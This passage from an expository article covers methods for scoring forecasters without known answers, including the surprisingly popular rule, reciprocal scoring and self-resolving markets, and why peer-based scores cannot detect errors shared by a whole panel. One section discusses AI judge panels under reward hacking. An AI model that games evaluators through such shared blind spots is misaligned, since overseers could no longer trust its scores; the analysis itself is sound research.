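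Even so, the second question helps if the panel includes a few outsiders. Suppose some surveyors have visited households and correctly answer "no". They also know what the register shows and predict the vote accurately. The register-readers don't expect them and predict as before. "No" then becomes surprisingly popular once surveyors make up more than 16% of the panel, so four surveyors alongside twenty epidemiologists would be enough, though one would not. Under correlated agreement, surveyors had to be in the majority before they earned more than the register-readers.

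### Tests on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on seven groups. Three groups, of 51, 32 and 33 people at MIT and Princeton, judged 50 statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", where Y was a state and X its largest city. Another 39 people, recruited online, judged 80 trivia statements. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from pictures whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had already established the correct answers. Twenty art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students priced 90 works of twentieth-century art. Everyone also predicted how the others would answer.

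Across all 490 items, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, but made only 14% fewer on trivia. In the trivia study, the average predicted split was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the statements, compared with 22% in the other studies. People apparently had little idea what others would say, which left the rule few opportunities to overturn a majority.

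The questions in these studies were well suited to testing a method meant to correct majorities, so 21% is not an estimate of what the rule would gain on an ordinary set of questions. A list of largest cities is very likely to produce a popular error that a minority recognises as popular, since anyone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital can easily guess why others say Philadelphia. For the trivia study, the researchers used pilot surveys to select statements so that the majority was wrong about as often as it was right.

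Forecasts are a harder test, because no minority can already know who will win next week's game. The first such test covered all 256 regular-season games of American football's National Football League (NFL) in 2017. The original paper reported that the rule predicted 174 games correctly, slightly more than a simple majority vote. In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected a coding error, which reduced the count to 170, slightly fewer than the majority vote of the same people got right. These people were online participants who rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable". The rule still did better than 69 of 94 media experts.

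The rule can rest on a small difference between actual and expected support, as two of the games show. For Seattle against Philadelphia, 42% of participants chose Seattle and the group expected 34% to, so the rule picked Seattle, which won. For Cleveland against Pittsburgh, 22% chose Cleveland and the group expected 20% to. The rule therefore picked Cleveland, against the view of more than three-quarters of the participants, and Pittsburgh won.

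Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered follow-up studies on football, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball. They also gave participants a knowledge quiz to identify experts without relying on self-assessment. The table compares the number of correct predictions, counting ties as half, with the results of statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

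| Events | Whose answers | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 116.5 | 111 | 134 |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on the quiz | 127.5 | 130 | 134 |
| 110 election races | All online participants | 87 | 88 | 95 |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 85 | 79 | 95 |
| 110 election races | Highest quiz scorers | 87.5 | 91 | 95 |
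| 465 basketball games | Fans and sport psychology students | 306.5 | 313 | 317 |

Among people with tested knowledge, the rule beat the majority each time, but by only 2.5 games, 3.5 races and 6.5 games. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Among people who only claimed to be experts, the rule did worse than the majority, perhaps because such people are no better than anyone else at judging what others know. In every row, the rule also did worse than a forecast based on evidence from outside the group, such as polls and past results.

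Small studies could miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated 30 ideal reasoners answering 50 questions, the rule's lead over the majority was statistically significant only 39% of the time. But the simulated people satisfied every assumption of the theorem, so the simulations don't show how large the advantage is among real forecasters.

Later work has tried to extract more information from the same two questions. The original rule doesn't always give more weight to people with better information. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) developed a version that uses probabilities instead of votes and, in theory, always gives these people more weight. It beat the original on 500 problems, and the people who contributed most to its decisions were right more often on similar problems. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie,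 Wilkening and Howe, 2020) had earlier proposed using people's predictions about others to find experts who have no track record. Both ideas depend on some people in the group having better information, which isn't the case when the whole group shares a misconception.

There is less evidence about the truth serum as a way to pay people. Most experimenters told participants that they would earn the most by being honest, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it works, though it would presumably work as well with any other formula. In one exception, Weaver and Prelec said nothing about honesty and only showed people their scores as they went through a list of names, some of them invented. People claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names as the survey went on. This suggests that the scores can discourage bluffing, but it doesn't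 show that they would help people who sincerely believe something false.

### Evidence that everyone counts

The art study found a kind of shared error that is easier to correct. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues argue that each professional reasonably lowers her estimate because she knows expensive art is rare, and a vote then counts that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule compensated by lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

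Asa Palley and Jack Soll dealt with the same problem for numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2018). They ask each person for her own estimate and for a prediction of the group's average estimate. If the average estimate is x̄ and the average prediction is z̄, the simplest form of their correction is

x̄ + (x̄ − z̄).

In other words, it moves the group's average away from what people expected it to be, by the size of the gap.

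Suppose a vaccination drive reduced deaths by 20%, but a national report that every epidemiologist has read puts the reduction at 60%. Each epidemiologist also has noisy private figures from her own district, which average 20% across the country. Everyone gives the two sources equal weight, so the average estimate is 40%. When predicting the group's average, each assumes that her colleagues have read the same report and that their private figures probably centre on her own estimate. The predictions therefore average 50%, halfway between the report's 60% and the average estimate of 40%. The correction gives 40 + (40 − 50) = 30%, which halves the error.

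An operator who knew how much weight people gave their private figures could remove all of it. Here the weight is one half, so dividing the gap of −10 by it gives −20, which brings the estimate down to 20%. Operators rarely know the weight, so they are left with the simple version. In a large group that fits the model, that version moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough.

In a small group, the correction can make the estimate worse. With equal weights, it multiplies the random error in the average by 1.5, and if the national report is accurate, it only adds noise. It can also move the estimate in the wrong direction if people misjudge each other. If the epidemiologists had underestimated their colleagues' trust in the report and predicted an average of 35%, the correction would have raised the estimate from 40% to 45%.

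If nobody has private figures, everyone answers 60% and expects everyone else to, so there is no gap between answers and predictions, and the estimate stays at 60%. The correction also falls short if the private figures share a fault. For example, if every district uses the same flawed form, the private figures might average 44% instead of 20%. The average estimate is then 52%, the average prediction is 56%, and the correction gives 48%. Even an operator who knew the exact weights would get 44%, because the calculation assumes that the private figures are right on average.

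## What does reciprocal scoring reward when both panels share a bias?

Reciprocal scoring compares each forecaster with a group chosen for its skill, whereas Bayesian truth serum and payments for matching use whoever else answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records on resolved questions and dividing them into two panels that don't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other panel's median, measured by squared distance. The idea is that a skilled panel's median will be near the truth, so a forecaster who aims at the median will also be aiming at the truth.

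The method is meant for long-range questions and for questions about the effects of a policy. Suppose forecasters predict deaths in a pandemic with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who believes masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues therefore ask how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed, and subtract the answer from a baseline forecast. They then score forecasters against the other panel's median instead of the actual outcome.

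Reciprocal scoring is still a form of output agreement, with numbers instead of labels and more skilled partners, so it can have several equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They might all write 0 without trying, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win.

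This argument holds even if 500 million is wrong. If all the serious models left out the same kind of pandemic and the real figure were two billion, the three forecasters would still work hard, agree and collect the prize.

### Expected objections

Karger and colleagues address the worry that a forecaster who finds a rare source, such as an untranslated article, might ignore it because the other panel won't have seen it. They recommend large panels whose members share information with each other. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if all 50 search in the same places, so that either everyone finds it or nobody does, that chance is 90%. Anyone who finds it also has to convince enough fellow panelists to move the median.

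To discourage laziness, organisers can recruit people who value their reputations, require visible contributions to the discussion and reward well-argued written reasons. To stop friends on opposite panels from agreeing on a number, they can keep membership anonymous, monitor how people reason and use more than two panels. These precautions are sensible but don't address an honest mistake that both panels make.

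The last worry is that a forecaster who expects the other panel to be biased will adjust her report to match. Karger and colleagues answer that she has little reason to expect bias from people with strong records, such as "superforecasters", who performed in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments and were well calibrated on a broad range of questions. This reply addresses only bias that forecasters expect. If they share a bias that none of them suspects, they will honestly report biased numbers without making any adjustment.

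The records also cover only certain kinds of questions. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournaments used questions that would resolve soon and that the question writers judged to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of resolving yes. Nobody had tested whether the methods for selecting and training superforecasters could produce teams that cope with rare catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers also helped invent reciprocal scoring, and one of their examples of a question it could handle is the future death toll from pandemics.

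### Shifting every signal

Karger and colleagues support the method with a simple model. The true answer is θ. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to θ plus random noise that averages zero, and more effort, e, reduces the variance of the noise to 1/e. She then reports a number f, and her satisfaction is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's reports and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The weight α measures how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others. (It has nothing to do with circles.) Her best report is a weighted average:

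f = [α × (her estimate of θ) + π × (her estimate of f̄)] / (α + π).

Because the signals are centred on the truth, her own signal is her best estimate of both θ and f̄, so she reports it. Her expected loss from noise is (α + π)/e. A larger prize gives her more reason to make an effort, and Karger and colleagues advise organisers who want accuracy to offer large prizes.

Now suppose that the signals are centred on θ + b instead. A vaccination drive cut deaths by 20%, but a faulty register adds 20 percentage points to everyone's figures. Every report rises by b and so does the other panel's median, so the distance between them stays the same:

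(f + b) − (median + b) = f − median.

The table gives an example with three members of one panel. The other panel's median is 20% if the register is sound and 40% if it is faulty.

| Report with a sound register | Report with a faulty register | Squared distance from the other median, in both cases | Squared error, sound register | Squared error, faulty register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 34% | 36 | 36 | 196 |
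| 21% | 41% | 1 | 1 | 441 |
| 25% | 45% | 25 | 25 | 625 |

The score measures error perfectly when the register is sound. If the register is faulty, each forecaster gets the same score as before, but the errors are much larger and the forecaster nearest the truth scores worst of the three. The incentive to work hard doesn't change, because b has no effect on the noise. A larger prize therefore makes the forecasts cluster more tightly around 40%, so the panels look more reliable but are no closer to 20%.

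A forecaster who discovers the fault, and knows its size, has a different problem. She can estimate θ correctly, but she expects the others to report θ + b on average. Putting both into the formula gives her best report:

[αθ + π(θ + b)] / (α + π) = θ + πb/(α + π).

If α = 1, π = 9 and b = 20, she reports 38%, which keeps 18 of the 20 points of error. With a smaller prize, π = 1, she would keep 10 points, and with π = 99 she would keep 19.8. So the large prizes that encourage effort also encourage her to repeat an error she knows about. The organiser can't easily find a compromise without being able to observe α.

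The average error shrinks as more forecasters learn of the fault, but less than proportionally. Ignoring noise, suppose that half the forecasters know about the fault and know how many others do. If the average report is m points too high, the informed half report 0.9m points too high and the rest report 20 points too high. Solving m = 0.5 × 0.9m + 0.5 × 20 gives an average error of 18.2 points. Even if 90% of forecasters knew, the average would still be 10.5 points too high, because each of them would allow for the others' reluctance to lower their reports.

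Karger and colleagues use the median in their studies, which changes this result. As long as informed forecasters are a minority, they do not affect a noise-free median and still do best to report 38%. Once they are a majority on both panels, and know it, they can all report 20%.

### Two studies

For their first study, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online, of whom 1,284 remained after exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks and impossible forecasts. The participants answered ten questions about 30 June, less than four weeks away, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group's prizes rewarded accuracy, measured by Brier score, another's rewarded being closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the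 control group's were awarded by lottery.

The researchers rescaled squared errors so that the control group had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Median error, best estimates | Median error, whole range of estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
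| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the Brier group, and both were clearly more accurate than the control group. On the other measure, which also included forecasts of how high or low each number might go, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality.

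But this study hardly tests for shared error. The researchers scored the superforecasters themselves on outcomes, which tied the benchmark to the ground truth. This is impossible for questions that never resolve. The study's questions were also easy for a skilled panel, because they were only weeks from resolving and past data were readily available.

The participants also had little idea where the panel would differ from them. For new Covid cases in India on 30 June, the superforecasters' median forecast was 75,362, the Brier group's was 118,030 and the reciprocal group's was 121,739. The reciprocal group was slightly further from the panel, even though its prize depended on matching it. Its members had probably given their own best guesses, as the designers hoped. If they had been able to predict the panel's mistakes, they would have had a reason to copy them.

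The second study was closer to how the method would be used in practice. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks predicting American Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021. For each year, they forecast a baseline and the deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Together, they expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save more than 40,000 lives that year, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost none.

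The close agreement between teams that never communicated, which Karger and colleagues find encouraging, could have come from errors in shared sources. These forecasters drew on published epidemiological models, medical research and news stories, and the two teams may have relied on similar ones.

The baseline forecasts eventually resolved, allowing a rare check on the accuracy of reciprocally scored forecasts. The pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was 110,212, but there had already been almost 317,000 deaths by 29 September. The median forecaster had given a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year.

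Reciprocal scoring probably didn't cause these errors, since at least some other projections for 2020 were similarly low several weeks later. But it gave forecasters no reason to correct them. A forecaster who predicted 379,000 deaths for 2020 would have been about 100,000 away from the typical forecast, which would have reduced her bonus.

Errors in the baseline may not matter much for comparing policies. The researchers estimated each policy's effect by subtracting one forecast from another, so an error that lowers both by the same amount cancels out. A shared mistake about the policy itself would still distort the estimate. The forecasters considered the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several later studies found comparatively weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Later evidence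 fit other rankings better. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a later study of 114 European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings did relatively little.

After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about whether they had reported what they believed. Twelve said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. Seven people said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four had thought the other group might be biased in a certain direction, which is the informed forecaster's situation in the model.

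### Forecasting the end of the world

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper from early 2022, proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of long-range threats to humanity. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months forecasting and debating dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030.

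In this version, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. A forecaster who knew about a shared bias could therefore report her real belief in her own forecast and allow for the bias in her predictions of the others, which removes the pressure to misreport. But the score measures how well she understands other people's opinions, and organisers still have to decide what they can infer from it about her own.

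According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. If people who understand their peers also tend to understand the world, those lower estimates deserve extra weight. However, superforecasters predicted other superforecasters better than experts did, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts, so they might predict each other well even if they were all wrong about extinction.

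The choice of reference panel also matters when the panels disagree. A forecast of 5% is close to the experts' median but five times the superforecasters' figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides discussed their disagreement but had not materially changed each other's views after four months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 of the shorter-range questions that have since resolved. The tournament scored these questions on outcomes, so they don't test reciprocal scoring. They do show that two groups of capable forecasters can make the same mistake, as both did on AI. The table gives the probabilities from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table's first three rows are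 about standard tests of AI models.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
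| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but both groups gave all four results less than a 50% chance. Suppose an organiser had scored the Olympiad question by squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%. A forecaster who said 60% would have received a penalty of 0.33, and one who said 5% would have received less than 0.001. Their Brier scores, based on the actual result, would have been 0.16 for the forecaster who said 60% and 0.90 for the one who said 5%.

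Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. An organiser who wanted the more accurate reference panel would have had to choose the experts for AI and the superforecasters for hydrogen.

Some other findings in the review support reciprocal scoring. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of participants' forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so a skilled group's median is a reasonable standard to score against for many questions. But the median didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. The institute also found almost no correlation between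 people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-range risks, so track records give an organiser little help in deciding whose median to trust about extinction.

### Letting the last forecaster decide

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the other panel with one person who has seen everyone else's forecasts. Forecasters arrive one at a time, look at all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from p to q receives

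r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

A forecaster's score is positive if her forecast fits r better than the previous one did. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group that agrees to keep writing the same number earns nothing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the person whose forecast decides their pay. With enough forecasters in between, their evidence outweighs the effect of any one false report.

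Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters share a common prior, their signals are independent given the truth, and every signal is at least somewhat informative. The final forecaster then has everyone's evidence and becomes, in their words, "a reasonable proxy for the ground truth". They point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same independence assumption to guarantee honesty. But an ordinary market eventually pays according to the outcome, even if that assumption is false.

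Suppose the epidemiologists' register lists a failed programme as a success. Each epidemiologist knows that readings like hers are right about 74% of programmes. If they treat their readings as independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds of success by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. After nine yeses and one no, the market probability of success would be above 99.9%. Yet even someone who knew exactly what the register showed should put the probability no higher than 80%, because the register is wrong about one programme in five.

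If the epidemiologists allow for their common source, the market settles near 80%. That forecast is sensible given what they know, but the payments still reward moving the market away from the true outcome. An epidemiologist who moved it from 50% to 74% gains 0.18, whereas in an ordinary market she would have lost 0.65 once it became clear that the programme had failed.

The outsider who surveyed households has a better chance here than under reciprocal scoring, because later forecasters can learn from her. Suppose her survey indicates failure when the market is at 80%. Since her surveys are right 90% of the time, she lowers the probability to 31%. If the later forecasters know how accurate her surveys are, they keep it near 31% and she earns 0.57. If they assume that she has misread the register, they push it back to 80% and she loses 0.52.

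*Self-resolving prediction markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if M out of N traders manipulate the price in one direction, the chance that they distort the final rewards is M/N. A sincerely held false belief can distort the rewards in the same way. If 19 of 20 traders share it, there is a 95% chance that one of them will trade last. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could put trusted forecasters at the end, but this would correct a shared error only if those forecasters had evidence that the others lacked.

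Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this on real forecasters, and they call such experiments the most important next step. Lehmann describes an earlier market in which traders bet on which scientific studies would replicate. The organisers paid them according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and the market's predictions turned out to be correct for 75% of the replications. But the traders had expected the replications to decide their pay, so they had the usual reasons to aim for the truth, and the market was not a real test of peer-based scoring.

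## Could any score computed from the reports alone detect a shared error?

Output agreement, correlated agreement, Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring use different formulas, but they share a flaw. If the register shows that a programme succeeded, each method gives forecasters who rely on the register the same score whether the programme worked or failed. A more sophisticated formula computed from the reports alone wouldn't fix this.

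### Two worlds with the same reports

Suppose the register shows that a malaria programme succeeded, which is true in world A and false in world B. The epidemiologists see the same figures in both worlds, so they give the same answers, confidence, predictions about their colleagues and written reasons. If R stands for all of these reports, a score is some calculation S(R), which must also be the same in both worlds.

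The epidemiologists sometimes misread the register, so R varies by chance. But every possible R is equally likely in the two worlds:

P(R | A) = P(R | B).

Every possible score is then also equally likely whether the register is right or wrong, even if the formula involves random pairings. If a test raises an alarm for 70% of the programmes that the register wrongly shows as successes, it will also raise an alarm for 70% of those that the register rightly shows as successes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the register is right stay at four to one whether or not the test raises an alarm.

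Asking about more programmes doesn't help the operator detect a shared error. With a thousand programmes, the operator could estimate the distribution of reports precisely. But if the epidemiologists' opinion of the register stayed the same, that distribution would be identical whether the register was right about every programme or only half of them. Reports can depend on the truth only through the forecasters' evidence, and here all the evidence comes through the register.

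Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, made this argument about the many algorithms that rate paid data labelers by how well they agree with one another. If all the workers know the right labels and report them, the algorithm should rate everyone as informed. If they all report a shared prejudice that happens to produce the same pattern of labels, the algorithm gets the same input and wrongly gives the same rating. One of their examples is translation, where people may assume that a foreign word means what it sounds like. (The German word *Gift* means poison.) Della Penna and Reid worried mainly about workers who know better but expect the others to follow the prejudice. Their proof uses only the reports, so it applies equally to workers who sincerely hold the prejudice.

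### What everybody knows

According to Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, a payment can draw out essentially only common knowledge if the operator assumes nothing about who knows what. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, when two players see a picture of a dachshund, "dog" is common knowledge if both can recognise a dog and this is itself common knowledge between them. "Dachshund" is not common knowledge if only one of them can recognise the breed.

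Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer based on common knowledge, and in which either would lose money by changing her answer. They also prove that no payment scheme can guarantee such an equilibrium with more specific answers for every possible group. (A flat fee makes honesty as good as any other choice, but no better.)

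The proof of the second result uses a case in which one expert is among people who have seen nothing relevant. The other people's reports don't depend on the truth, so whichever report scores best for the expert in one situation scores best in all of them. Her honest answer changes with the situation, so honesty can't always be her only best choice. The outsider who surveys households has a milder version of this problem.

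In the formal model, common knowledge can't be false, but the players also rely on a common prior, and the proof doesn't require that prior to be accurate. Suppose a group's only relevant common knowledge is that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania, and its common prior gives such a city a 95% chance of being the state capital. The best answer based on common knowledge is then "Philadelphia". If everyone gives that answer and expects everyone else to, anyone who writes "Harrisburg" loses money, and the misconception looks to the group just like something everybody knows.

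Players can do even worse than this. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players, here called Amanda and Ben, each earn a dollar if they agree on whether a hidden shape is a star or a triangle.

| Case | Probability | Shape | What Amanda knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Star | It's a star | It's case 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | Triangle | It's a triangle | It's case 1 or 2 |
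| 3 | 25% | Triangle | It's a triangle | It's case 3, so a triangle |

In the first two cases Ben thinks a star is slightly more likely (53%), so his honest answer is "star". When Amanda sees a triangle, there is a 58% chance that it's case 2 and Ben will say "star", so she does better to say "star" too. Since Amanda now says "star" every time, Ben should as well. In case 3 both are certain that the shape is a triangle, yet both say "star". The answer based on common knowledge would have been "triangle", which has a 60% chance of being right.

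This kind of spiral doesn't occur when players estimate an average and lose money according to the squared distance between their estimates. Waggoner and Chen show that players who reason about each other then arrive at the estimate based on common knowledge. That would still disappoint the ministry, because the estimate leaves out anything that only one player has seen.

These are worst-case results, and a scheme can do better for some groups. Waggoner and Chen (2013) point out in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum avoid the limit only by making assumptions about what the operator knows or how the participants' signals are related.

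### Votes and confidence

Asking people how confident they are provides more information than a vote, but votes and confidence together are still not enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues proved that this is true even with infinitely many perfect reasoners, because any answer could be right under some common prior. The models of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions illustrate this, since they have identical votes and confidence but opposite answers.

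The proof shows how to find that prior. The prior probability of the answer assumed to be right is one divided by a sum that has one term for each belief. Each term is the share of people who hold that belief, divided by the probability they give to the answer.

Suppose 95% of people say "yes", 5% say "no", and everyone is 90% confident in their own answer. By Bayes' rule, we can find the probability everyone initially gave the right answer if we divide each group's share by the probability that group now gives the right answer, add the results, and take the reciprocal. If "yes" is right, the sum is 0.95/0.9 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.56, so everyone started with a 64% probability of "yes". If "no" is right, the sum is 0.95/0.1 + 0.05/0.9 = 9.56, so everyone started with a 10% probability of "no".

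| | If "yes" is right | If "no" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "yes" | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence of both groups | 90% | 90% |
| Common prior for "yes" | 64% | 90% |
| Votes for "yes" in the opposite world | 19% | 99.9% |
| Average prediction of the vote for "yes" | 84% | 99% |

In the right-hand column, a huge and confident majority is wrong, although nobody reasoned incorrectly. The recipe fails only if some people give the chosen answer no chance. The last row shows why Prelec and colleagues ask people to predict the vote. The vote for "yes" is higher than predicted in one column and lower in the other, so the surprisingly popular rule gets both right.

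Votes are still useful evidence. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) simulated many questions of this kind and found that majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% did little better than chance. But the simulated voters had independent evidence, and the percentages depend on how the simulated questions were chosen.

### Moving the error into the truth

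For numerical scores, it is easy to construct two worlds that produce identical reports. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do this for panels of AI models that judge answers to a prompt, but their algebra applies to any panel. Leaving aside each judge's general tendency to be generous or harsh,

score = true quality + judge's error.

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero across the answers. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. It cancels out, so every score stays the same. Here is one answer with three judges, first as it is and then with h = −4:

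8 + (−1, 0, +1) = (7, 8, 9)

4 + (+3, +4, +5) = (7, 8, 9)

In the first line, the answer deserves an 8, and the judges are right on average. In the second, it deserves a 4, and all three judges overrate it. Suppose the only other answer gets scores of 5, 4 and 3. Its h must be +4, so its true quality is 4 in the first world and 8 in the second. The judges prefer the first answer in both worlds, but it is the worse one in the second.

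Measuring how much the judges disagree doesn't reveal a shared error, because an error that shifts every report equally leaves the differences between reports unchanged. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance V and an independent private part with variance U. The average of J judges then has an error variance of V + U/J, while their expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from that average, is U(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on V.

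| Four judges | Expected disagreement | Error variance of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Large shared error (V = 9, U = 1) | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| No shared error (V = 0, U = 4) | 3 | 1 |

The panel that disagrees four times as much is far more accurate. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying a shared error takes outside evidence or further assumptions. They also bound the damage such errors do when someone picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

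### An assumption that hides the problem

The most tempting assumption is that errors are independent given the truth. It seems to let an operator grade forecasters without knowing a single right answer. Suppose three forecasters answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. If the first two have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability c₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which rearranges to

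2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two that involve the first forecaster, dividing by the third and taking the square root gives

2a₁ − 1 = √[(2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) / (2c₂₃ − 1)].

Any two epidemiologists who read the register agree 82% of the time. Each bracket is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and the inferred accuracy is 90%. Their real accuracy is 74%, because the 90% measures how accurately they read the register. The formula assumes that one hidden yes-or-no fact lies behind all the answers, and it finds the accuracies that would explain the agreement. Here that fact is the register's verdict, but the operator takes it to be the truth.

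The result is worse if the outsider replaces one of the three. She agrees with each register-reader 69.2% of the time, so her figure is √(0.384 × 0.384 / 0.64) = 0.48, which means an accuracy of 74%.

| | Inferred accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Register-readers | 90% | 74% |
| Outsider | 74% | 90% |

A square root can also be negative. For the three register-readers, the negative solution is an accuracy of 10%, which would describe people who report the opposite of what they see. Kong and Schoenebeck call pairs like this "indistinguishable scenarios" and use them to prove their result about swapped answers, since one group's swapped reports look exactly like another group's honest ones. An operator can rule out the negative solution by assuming that forecasters do better than chance, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that they all relied on the register.

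A fourth forecaster lets the operator check the independence assumption, since there are now six agreement rates and only four accuracies to explain them. Four register-readers pass the check because the register's verdict explains all their answers. Two register-readers and two household surveyors fail it. If each agreement rate is doubled and reduced by one, the value for the two readers times the value for the two surveyors is 0.41, while pairing each reader with a surveyor gives a product of 0.15. These products would be equal if a single hidden fact explained all the answers, so the operator knows that at least two sources are involved. But the surveyors agree with each other 82% of the time, as the readers do, and swapping the two pairs would leave all the agreement rates unchanged. The answers therefore don't show which pair is right 90% of the time and which 74%.

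Forecasters' confidence can sometimes reveal a shared source. Epidemiologists who know the register's record are 74% confident in their answers. If they were right 74% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree only 61.5% of the time, so an agreement rate of 82% should make the operator suspicious. (It could also mean that their errors are independent and they are underconfident, being right 90% of the time.) But if they all wrongly believe that the register is never wrong, they report 90% confidence, and independent forecasters with 90% accuracy would agree exactly 82% of the time, so the operator sees no warning sign.

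### Getting the answer back

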